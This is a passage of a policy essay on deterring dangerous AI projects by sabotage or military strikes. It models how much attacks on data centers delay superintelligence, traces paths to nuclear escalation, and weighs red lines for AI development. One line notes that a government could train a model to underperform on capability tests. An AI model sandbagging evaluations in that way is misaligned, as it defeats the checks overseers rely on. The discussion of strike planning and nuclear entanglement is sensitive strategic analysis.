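| Chip factories | 115 | 7 months | Threshold comes 9 months early |
| Both | 25 | 14 months | Delay falls to 3 months |
| Both, then most new chips as they arrive | 11.5 | 25 months | Delay falls to 12 months |

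The attack on both data centers and factories leaves 10 of the 100 units and cuts the supply of new ones to a tenth, so the country always has a tenth of what it had planned. But its effective computing power still grows 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3), or tenfold in about 14 months, so it reaches each planned level about 14 months late.

Nationalizing the chips makes up for most of this loss. Before the attack, the company had 25 units and used about 16 of them for research. Afterwards, the government can give the company 9 of the country's 10 surviving units for research. The company's research then loses less than half of its computing power, even though the country has lost 90 per cent.

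After a weaker attack, the company could end up with more computing power for research than it had before. The government could have nationalized the chips without being attacked, but an attack gives it a reason to do so. In one example given with the model, China blockades Taiwan to slow American AI, which frightens Washington into giving one company far more chips than it would otherwise have had.

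The full model has the same pattern. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing computing power barely delays superintelligence, because each year's new chips outnumber all the old ones. Attacking the chip factories causes a delay almost ten times as long at best. The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

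The simple version gives shorter delays partly because it assumes that algorithms keep improving as fast as before the attack. Progress would probably slow with fewer chips for experiments. If algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year after the attack, the 14-month delay would become about 20 months.

The model's range depends on several forecasts, any of which could be badly wrong, and on the assumption that the attacked state will pay whatever is needed to keep building on schedule. The author accepts that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to finance new data centers that could also be attacked, so the delay could be longer if the government didn't replace their money.

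However, the model assumes that the attack works, which would be very hard to achieve. An attacker would have to hit several dozen data centers and supply chain sites, some with several buildings or power connections to destroy. China would have to hit more sites than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to strike so far from home.

### What the attacker cannot bomb

Even a very destructive attack on computing power leaves much of an AI project intact. The developer can restore the model's weights from a copy kept elsewhere, as some of Amazon's customers did with their data. It still has its methods, and if most of its staff work away from the site, they can keep experimenting on any chips that remain. If algorithms keep improving, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, the project may need fewer chips by the time it has replaced the ones it lost.

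Chip factories are harder to replace. Fewer than a dozen plants do the most advanced chipmaking and packaging, and the model's author thinks destroying them would probably prevent the production of more than 90 per cent of new AI computing power for years. Such an attack works best early. In the simple version of the model, if the threshold were four years away and the factories stayed closed, the delay would be about 13 months instead of 7. But four years ahead, a government would have very little evidence that the project was dangerous, and by the time it had better evidence, most of the chips would already be in the data centers.

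China would also harm itself by attacking factories in Taiwan, since its AI developers rely heavily on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips made there. An American attack on the same factories would make even less sense, because they mainly supply American companies.

### When the delay runs out

A delay of one to three years could still let a close rival catch up or take the lead. Supporters of MAIM could also say that a developer facing the loss of several years' work has good reason to negotiate before anyone attacks.

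But an attack that only delays the danger is worth much less than one that removes it. In the worked example of the exposure window, a successful attack saved the rival from a loss of 40. Suppose that loss is spread evenly over 20 years and the attack postpones it by three. The rival then saves 6. If it is 90 per cent sure of the danger and the attack has a 60 per cent chance of working, its expected gain is about 3.2, compared with 21.6 before. That is less than the 6 it expects to lose by covert sabotage, and far less than the 20 it expects to lose by bombing. Bombing could make sense only if the rival used those three years to catch up or to reach a lasting agreement.

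Otherwise it would need seven successful attacks to hold off the loss for all 20 years, each with its own risk of war. Later attacks would also be harder than the first, because the victim would prepare for them.

The UAE's planned 5-gigawatt AI campus was to cover 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials now expect to build most of it as a network of data centers across the country, perhaps with some underground. The sources are anonymous and the plan isn't final. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is going ahead on the original site with some added protection, even though Iran's armed forces in April published a video threatening it.

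Spreading chips across many sites makes it much harder to destroy nearly all of them at once. Suppose a country divides its chips evenly among ten sites and an attack on each has an independent 60 per cent chance of success. The attacker would have about an 83 per cent chance of destroying at least half the sites, but only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying nine or more. Both the simple version and the full model suggest that losing half would do little to delay a determined government. Training one model across distant sites is slower and more difficult, but a country that expects to be bombed again may accept this.

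The victim would also be less willing to cooperate, as Iraq was after the raid on Osirak. The analyst who modeled the delay expects the surviving AI projects to move into protected sites under military or intelligence control and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. That would waste much of the delay for anyone who had hoped researchers would use it to make AI safe. The attacker would also know less about how far the projects had come, and so about when the delay would end.

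## How a strike could lead to conventional or nuclear war

A government that loses data centers to an attack can retaliate. If both countries have nuclear weapons, each further step carries some risk of a war that neither wanted. Nobody has yet fought such a war over AI, so the evidence comes from research on conventional war between nuclear powers, a dispute over what AI could do to nuclear forces, and recent clashes in which nuclear powers came under attack.

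An attack on a rival's AI could lead to a wider war if the rival retaliates, or if the attack damages systems that also serve nuclear forces. War could also start because a country fears that a rival's AI will find its nuclear forces, or because of a conflict over Taiwan.

### Retaliation

Suppose China destroys a large American data center with missiles because it believes the developers there are close to superintelligence. Several things must then happen before the two countries are in a major war:

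1. Washington blames China. This would be easy after a missile strike, but covert sabotage might never get this far.
2. The president decides to retaliate with force. He could instead impose sanctions or answer with a cyberattack, and governments have usually shown such restraint after cyberattacks.
3. The retaliation costs Beijing much more than it expected.
4. Beijing strikes again, and neither government can find a point at which to stop without seeming to have lost.

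Misjudgment is most likely in the choice of targets. If Chinese missiles destroyed an American AI project, Washington might not be satisfied with a matching strike on Chinese data centers. American officials who had believed that the project would decide their country's future might think that destroying a few Chinese sites did not make up for its loss. They might attack the bases that launched the missiles, the satellites that guided them or the Chinese power grid. Beijing could regard any of these replies as the start of a general war if it saw its own attack as a narrow measure against one dangerous project, while Washington might consider the same reply restrained because foreign missiles had landed in the United States.

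Hendrycks and colleagues accept that in dire circumstances states might widen the conflict and threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing is probably unnecessary, so a war of this kind would mean that MAIM had already gone wrong. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that direct attacks on data centers or researchers would likely start wars.

Like Fearon, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argues on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the side that cares more tends to prevail in a dispute between nuclear powers. This can help end a crisis if one side plainly cares less and gives way. But in a dispute over superintelligence, both governments might think their survival was at stake, and each might wait for the other to back down.

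The fighting could still stop early. Once the attacker has destroyed the project, it has little more to gain, and a victim that has retaliated once can claim to have shown that it will respond to attacks. But each side would have to believe that the other would not attack again.

### Damage to nuclear warning and command

*Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses "entanglement" for interactions between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. The same satellite may warn of a nuclear attack and help to shoot down conventional missiles. Some Chinese bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional missiles, and China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either kind of warhead. If an enemy attacks such a system to win a conventional war, it also weakens its owner's nuclear forces, or seems to be trying to.

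Acton (2019) calls these "incidental attacks" in *For Better or for Worse*. He thinks they are becoming more likely because China, Russia and the United States all have war plans that include attacks on an enemy's command and communications. They may also do more harm than they once would have, because cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups.

An attack on AI could lead directly to war if a data center or its power supply also served the armed forces. Nuclear command systems have their own protected networks and emergency power, so losing a commercial data center would probably not disable them. But officials in the attacked country might not know at first what the attacker was aiming at. The overlap between AI and military systems could also grow. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that AI is becoming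 more integrated with nuclear command.

A strike seems more likely to lead to war indirectly. To bomb data centers deep inside China, American forces might first attack the air defences, radars and communications that protect them. Some of these systems might also protect or control Chinese nuclear forces. The danger would then come more from the wider military operation than from the loss of the data centers.

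Acton and colleagues describe three ways in which entanglement could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one:

- **Crisis instability.** A country fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces. China might disperse its mobile missiles to protect them, and the United States might mistake this for preparation to fire them. Russia might threaten nuclear strikes or, in extreme circumstances, carry out a limited one to frighten the United States into stopping.
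- **Misinterpreted warning.** China might attack American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past American defences in Asia. Washington might wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.
- **The damage-limitation window.** American strategy includes plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them all. Washington might not expect a nuclear attack soon, but it might fear that losing its satellites and radars would make those plans impossible later. It would then have a reason to act at once.

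AI could bring data centers into the last of these. If the United States relied on a computing site to track Chinese mobile missiles, an attack on that site would threaten its plans for limiting damage, even if China only wanted to stop the training of a new model. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on its nuclear warning and command systems. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and thinks an enemy might dismiss it as bluster, which is dangerous if the United States means it.

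China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and Acton and colleagues report that almost all Chinese analysts trust the promise. Foreign experts are more doubtful. *Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge, 2017) argues that China might break it in a conventional war with the United States. American attacks on Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems could persuade Beijing that its nuclear forces would not survive, or that an American nuclear attack was coming. A limited nuclear strike might then seem the "least-bad response", either to gain a military advantage or to make the United States stop.

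The United States might attack China's nuclear forces without intending to. Al Majalla's *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, a reprint of a later essay by Talmadge, points out that the Pentagon developed its way of fighting in Iraq, Serbia, Libya and Afghanistan, none of which had nuclear weapons. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton gives the example of American forces hunting DF-26 missiles they believe are conventional. If the missiles were nuclear, China would see this as an attack on its deterrent.

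The two governments also seem to worry about different stages of escalation. *Dangerous Confidence?*, a 2019 study by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, finds that Chinese strategists are confident a war with the United States would stay conventional. American experts worry more that it would turn nuclear, but they are more confident than the Chinese that a nuclear exchange could stay limited. Chinese leaders might therefore miss the signs that a war was about to turn nuclear, and American leaders might think they could control a nuclear exchange once it began.

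For a war to turn nuclear in this way, one side has to hit an entangled system, the other has to see the strike as a threat to its nuclear forces, and the victim's leaders have to decide that using a few nuclear weapons is safer than waiting. The attacker could avoid sites it knows are entangled, and the victim could recognise that the strike had a conventional purpose or disperse its missiles without firing any. Leaders would have less time to make these decisions if China adopted a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack. In 2019, Acton thought China was more likely to do this during a crisis than as a routine policy.

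This research is about wars in which heavy bombing has already begun, so it gives little reason to think that one strike on an isolated data center would provoke a nuclear response. It gives much more reason to worry about what might follow if the victim retaliated and the fighting spread.

### Fear that AI will find the submarines and missiles

A state might also act before anyone has attacked its AI projects, because it expects a rival's AI to threaten its nuclear forces. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about this possibility for Foreign Affairs in 2025. On 80,000 Hours, they discussed three ways of escaping nuclear retaliation: a disarming first strike, a nearly perfect missile defence, and cutting the rival's leaders off from their forces. Fearon doubts the first two.

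#### How much AI would help

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other under water. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But the hunted state could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attack.

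Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, considers AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics as ways to detect submarines. He finds that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offers a real improvement, and an incremental one. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are now hard to find.

Missiles on trucks are more exposed. Armies already collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. An attacker would not need to find each truck exactly, because narrowing the search area reduces the number of nuclear warheads needed to cover it. The defender could respond by building decoys, hanging nets over roads or driving faster. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these measures are simple, so a country would not need equally good AI to protect itself.

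Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, is more worried. He argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. Much of the cost of military equipment is engineering, testing and paperwork, which AI might automate. A country with a large lead could then build fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived the strike.

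The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which favors the attacker. The defender would have the advantage if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold reduction, and he expects AI to reduce costs about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would only make the two weapons equally expensive, before counting interceptors that miss or hit cheap decoys. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

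A cyberattack on nuclear command is the hardest threat to assess. Winter-Levy thinks it is the most plausible way for AI to affect a country's ability to retaliate, though perhaps only by delaying retaliation while other forces find the country's submarines. The attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery. Even killing the enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack had destroyed the national command.

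Pimpale shows how individual parts of a first strike might become cheaper, but he is less convincing that a leader could trust them all to work together the first time. Fearon raised the same objection. But the attacker might not need complete success. The United States has long sought to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and for anyone who accepts that aim, losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. Most academic strategists think any nuclear retaliation would be so terrible that the difference hardly matters. A rival that knows American policy cannot be sure the president agrees with them, so even a modest improvement in the US ability to find the rival's missiles could alarm it.

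#### What a frightened state might do

This fear could cause a war only if a government believes that its nuclear forces will soon be vulnerable, that it cannot protect them in time, and that attacking is safer than waiting. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that such a government may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". The government might be wrong about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about how AI has changed the balance of power.

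Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, there may be dangerous "windows of vulnerability". A rival could see a new network of underwater sensors and respond to it, but it might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already collected. That could keep the rival calm for a time, but it would also make it hard for the United States to prove that it had made no such breakthrough.

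A window of this kind has opened before without a war. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy never came close to being able to find them all. This precedent is encouraging for slow changes, but it is much weaker evidence about a sudden advance that both governments believed would soon make one of them dominant.

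Pimpale sees three choices for the state that has fallen behind: build more nuclear weapons, negotiate limits, or try to close the gap in AI by sabotage and, at the extreme, by bombing data centers. He warns that the leading state has little reason to sign a treaty that helps only its rival. He also thinks attacks on AI projects would work only early, before the leader has trained the AIs that matter.

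Most governments would probably try building more weapons before attacking. However, some protective measures bring dangers of their own. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention giving junior commanders authority to launch and sending fewer signals that an enemy might intercept, both of which raise the risk of an accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that militaries relying on AI for decisions might be more likely to start major wars.

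Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in Lawfare that people who want to race to AGI face a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world. If it undermines deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike, and everyone will be in danger whoever wins. A third possibility is that AGI leaves deterrence intact but governments fear that it doesn't. The winner would then gain less than it hoped and still face rivals frightened enough to attack.

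### Taiwan and its chip factories

China might attack or blockade Taiwan partly to cut off America's supply of chips, or a war over Taiwan that began for other reasons might spread to data centers. AI would only add to the dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty, which is much older than the chip industry.

For chips to trigger a war, Beijing would have to accept harm to its own AI developers, which also rely on Taiwanese chips. That harm would deter Beijing less if American export controls already kept those chips out of China, or if Chinese factories could make equally good ones.

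China would then have to use force. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, says an amphibious assault across the 100-mile Taiwan Strait would be formidably difficult. A blockade would be easier to start and easier to call off. Washington would then have to decide how to respond, and could negotiate, send escorted ships or attack the Chinese navy. Under its policy of strategic ambiguity, the United States has traditionally not said what it would do if China threatened Taiwan. That may make both Beijing and Taipei more careful, but it also means Beijing could misjudge the American response.

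If American forces did fight, they might attack missile bases and command systems in China, which would bring the dangers of entanglement. Talmadge (2018) uses a Chinese campaign against Taiwan as her example of how the two countries might go to war. She thought such a war unlikely, but more likely to turn nuclear than most policymakers and analysts believed. Once at war, both countries would have less reason to spare each other's data centers, as the wars in the Gulf and Ukraine suggest.

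Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own AI chips so that it depends less on Taiwan. China would then gain less by attacking Taiwan's chip factories. Beijing might also think that the United States would be less willing to defend the island, although Washington has other reasons to defend it.

A war over Taiwan seems a more plausible route to nuclear danger than an isolated strike on an American data center. The United States and China have prepared for such a war for decades, and either could start it without bombing the other's homeland. But this route is the least specific to AI, and slower AI development would remove only one of the war's possible causes.

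### Why the fighting might stay limited

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though nuclear powers have fought each other and have often come under attack. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what strategists now call the stability-instability paradox. If two countries are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, because it would destroy both, they may feel safer fighting smaller wars.

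In May 2025, for example, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other's air bases and other targets with drones and missiles, and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Each seems to have believed it could hit the other quite hard without provoking nuclear retaliation, and on that occasion both were right.

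In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, although Moscow had long said that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could draw a nuclear response. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* says the most significant thing is that Ukraine attacked at all. Since Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on its own bombers, it is hard to believe that China or the United States would use them in response to an attack on a data center.

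This is strong evidence that nuclear retaliation is far from automatic, but weaker evidence about a contest over superintelligence. Ukraine was already fighting an invasion, and Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. India and Pakistan could stop after four days because neither thought that stopping would leave it permanently at the other's mercy. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a strategic monopoly might fear exactly that.

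The paradox also makes it harder to predict whether anyone would strike. Fear of nuclear war may stop a government from bombing a rival's data centers, and has probably prevented many other attacks. But a government that concludes from recent wars that nuclear threats are mostly bluff will be less afraid to strike. Malkasian and Constantino (2025), in *Nuclear Powers, Conventional Wars*, call this trend a "dangerous erosion of deterrence".

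Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, put the odds of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China at "somewhere between nil and zero". In a letter reproduced in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he objects that Talmadge assumes the United States would begin with a full-scale assault on Chinese military targets. The objection is a good one, because a war fought mainly at sea would threaten fewer entangled conventional and nuclear systems on the mainland. Talmadge herself says the risk is "not high in absolute terms".

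Blair's estimate is based on an experienced commander's judgment rather than a model, and it concerns war in general rather than an attack on AI. Acton and colleagues, Pimpale, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe how escalation could happen without estimating its probability. An invented calculation shows why a reliable figure would be hard to produce. Suppose that after China bombs an American data center there is a 60 per cent chance of military retaliation, then a 40 per cent chance of sustained fighting, then a 50 per cent chance that someone hits an entangled system, and then a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of nuclear use of 1.2 per cent.

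If each of the four chances were 50 per cent higher, the risk of nuclear war would be about 6 per cent, five times as high. In the worked example of the exposure window, where the rival counted nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, a risk of 1.2 per cent adds 12 to the expected loss from an attack that could gain at most 24. A risk of 6 per cent adds about 60, which is more than the attack could gain. A government that was moderately too optimistic at each step could therefore order a strike that it would have rejected had it judged the risk correctly.

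## Agreed ladders of escalation and red lines

A strike on an AI project is more likely to grow into a war if the victim misjudges what the attacker wants. Rivals could reduce this danger by making clear in advance how they will respond to each act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder, which ranks the ways of disrupting an AI project from mildest to most severe. Rivals would also have to agree on a trigger, the point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, which is much harder than agreeing on a ladder.

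### The rungs of the ladder

The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five rungs:

| Rung | What the saboteur does | What changes at the next rung |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information and leaves the project running | The saboteur starts to do damage |
| Covert sabotage | Degrades the work through hackers or insiders, and hides its role | The attack becomes public |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts the project or the services it depends on | The attacker uses physical force |
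| Kinetic attack | Destroys data centers or the power plants that supply them | The targets no longer have anything to do with AI |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks the rival's other assets | Nothing, as this is the top rung |

States spy on each other so much that they rarely treat spying as a reason to fight. Sabotage does damage, but a developer that finds intruders often cannot tell whether they came to spy or to sabotage.

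Covert sabotage and an overt cyberattack may do equal harm, but voters and allies will expect a government to respond to the overt one. The saboteur doesn't fully control which rung of the ladder it is on, because a journalist or security company may expose a covert operation, as happened with Stuxnet.

The most important threshold on the ladder is probably the one between cyberattacks and kinetic attacks. Almost any lawyer would call a missile strike on another country's territory an armed attack, and the UN Charter lets a country defend itself by force against an armed attack. Lawyers still disagree about which cyberattacks qualify, and surveys suggest that the public reacts less strongly to cyberattacks than to kinetic ones. The ladder ranks acts mainly by method, but the harm depends just as much on the target. Hackers who cut off a city's heating in winter by shutting down a power plant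 might kill more people than a missile strike on a remote data center.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on what deterrence would require, points out that the lower rungs of the ladder deter by denial and broader hostilities by punishment.

### Why both sides have to know it

Suppose Chinese hackers openly shut down an American data center. They might only want to stop one project, or they might be starting a war, since armed forces also begin wars by attacking networks. If the two governments have already agreed that such an attack is a limited act, Washington has some reason to believe Beijing will stop there.

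Each government has to know the ladder, know that the other knows it, and know that the other knows this too, which game theorists call common knowledge. Without it, Beijing may doubt that Washington sees the attack as limited, even if Washington does. Beijing may then prepare for a much bigger reply by dispersing its missiles, and Washington may take the dispersal as a sign of war. This is why advocates of MAIM want rivals to discuss the ladder openly rather than leave each to work it out alone.

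A ladder also gives the developer a chance to back down between rungs. *Refining MAIM* adds that a saboteur may not know whether mild measures will work until it tries them.

But the five rungs rank only the saboteur's actions. They don't cover how the victim may respond, and the response is what would most easily turn a limited attack into a war. Neither the United States nor China would readily sign a document that seemed to require it to tolerate the other's cyberattacks.

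Ranking covert sabotage as a minor act might also make it more common. *Refining MAIM* describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Both projects slowed but continued, and the author had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even bombing halt AI development in any exercise. The author admits that the sample is limited. The exercises suggest that rivals can stay on the lower rungs for a long time, but also that sabotage may not make either of them give up its project.

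### Kahn's ladder and skipped rungs

The best-known ladder, from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965), had 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to an all-out "spasm" war, and six thresholds. Kahn put the threshold of nuclear use after rung 20, so more than half of the ladder lay beyond it. The rungs covered a whole conflict, including both sides' moves. The MAIM ladder is far simpler, which makes it easier to recognise in a crisis but leaves a very large step between an open cyberattack and a missile strike.

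Kahn used the ladder to set out the options and did not expect leaders to climb it one rung at a time. He would have agreed with critics of such ladders, who object that real crises skip rungs.

Israel's attacks on Iraqi and Syrian reactors escalated differently. In 1979 saboteurs, whom most accounts identify as Israeli agents, blew up parts of Iraq's Osirak reactor while the parts were still in France. Israel bombed the reactor two years later. Against Syria in 2007, Israel went from espionage to bombing within months, with no known sabotage in between. It had discovered the reactor late and wanted to destroy it before it began operating.

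A government that discovered a dangerous AI project late would have the same reason to skip the lower rungs. A ladder can therefore keep a crisis limited only if the trigger comes early enough to leave time for the milder steps.

### What a red line has to do

*Refining MAIM* sets out seven conditions for deterrence:

1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
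3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival could gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

MIRI published the essay in a series that does not claim to speak for the whole institute. Its author thinks the biggest problem with MAIM is that it lacks a red line that is effective, clear and possible to monitor.

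A line also has to come early. The essay borrows the idea of "breakout" from nuclear policy, where it means the time a state would need to get from permitted activities to a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms, so that Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for one weapon. A red line for AI would have to satisfy a similar condition:

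time left after the crossing > time to detect it + time to decide + time to act

Hendrycks expects an intelligence recursion to take months. If it took nine, and a rival needed three to notice it and two to consult and give a warning, four months would remain for sabotage, perhaps enough to start with mild measures. If the recursion took only four months, it would be over before the rival had decided anything. *Refining MAIM* warns of something like the second case and describes the start of a recursion as about the latest point at which a state could react.

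*Refining MAIM* argues that threatening sabotage to obtain inspections is circular, because the threat depends on a red line that nobody can monitor without those inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening its rival's other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but it would then be starting at the top of the escalation ladder.

### A limit on computing power

The clearest red line would be a numerical limit on the computation used to train a model. In 2023 the Biden administration required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under an order that Trump has since revoked. European Union law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose systemic risks. These thresholds were meant to trigger regulatory requirements rather than attacks, but they show that governments can agree on the unit of measurement.

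*Refining MAIM* favors red lines at advanced chipmaking or at the concentration of chips in data centers. These lines would come long before a recursion. They would probably also be fairly easy to monitor for now because, as Barnett and Scher note, training takes many thousands of advanced chips. But drawing lines this early would also delay harmless and useful AI.

Any fixed limit on training compute would soon be out of date. If better algorithms make each chip three times as useful every year, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take about 10²⁶ in two years. If the yearly gain were ninefold, it would take only about 10²⁵. The rivals would have to keep lowering the limit to forbid the same system.

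A rival that watched only computing power would have missed a recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and found that scores on its benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

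The leading countries would also be past an early limit already, since their best models have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps a rival from starting something, from "compellence", which makes it stop or undo what it is already doing. He thought compellence was usually harder, partly because the rival has to give way in public. A threat to enforce an early limit would be compellence from the start.

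### A test of capabilities

A capability test would directly measure what rivals fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists candidate "critical capabilities", including highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Rivals could agree that no AI may pass a test for any of these.

*Refining MAIM* gives three reasons why this would be difficult. Capabilities tend to improve together, so a developer that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be, so they could cross the line by accident. They can also improve a finished model considerably with further training or with software that helps it work on longer tasks, so a model that was below the line when it was finished might later cross it.

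AI systems can also outgrow the tests used to measure them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results, on which AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the ceiling fifteen months later. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because that was near the limit of what its tests could measure. Two governments that had set their red line at 40-hour tasks would have needed a new test just as the line began to matter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also warns that such benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI does in practice.

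A government could also cheat by having its developers train a model to do badly on the test, which is much easier than hiding a data center.

### The start of an intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion because they consider it the most plausible path to dominance. Research in which AI only assists people would not cross that line.

Scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, proposed a similar red line in 2024: no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at American and Chinese institutions, consider how to implement this and point out that the criteria are unclear. If an engineer approves a hundred AI-designed experiments without reading them, it is hard to say whether that counts as human approval.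 Still, a red line that Chinese and American researchers are already discussing together is a better starting point than one that either government invented alone.

The problem is that developers are approaching the line gradually. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

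Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records for July, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude examined how people and AIs had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A foreign government would have little reason to trust a figure that the company's own AI produced.

The choice of measure matters as much as who does the measuring. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports another figure from Anthropic, which compares the hours worked by AI agents and by people. Suppose two governments had agreed that AI must not do more than half of the work:

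| Measure of AI's work at Anthropic | Reading | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | No |
| Research in which Claude collaborates or leads | Over 90% in August 2026 | Yes |
| Research that Claude does fully autonomously | None in August 2026 | No |
| Agents' working hours compared with people's | Agents overtook people in March 2026 | Yes |

No recursion had begun by the strict definition, but measured by hours worked, the company had crossed the line in March, when Claude led only about 1 per cent of its research, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If the governments had in February instead drawn the line at 10 per cent of research led by AI, Claude would have passed it by August at the latest, and a rival relying on published figures would have learned of this in mid-September.

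In September, OpenAI said that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. It hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's claim is about the length of a task and Anthropic's is about a share of the work, so nobody can tell from the two announcements which company is closer to a recursion. Each company also chose its own definition and did its own measuring.

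METR's study is the best outside check so far, but it left much open to dispute. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. Whether Anthropic had crossed a line drawn at "twice as fast" would then depend on whether the other causes counted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

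Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about a line of this kind. In August Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and said that "it's hard to say exactly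 how much" AI was speeding up the work.

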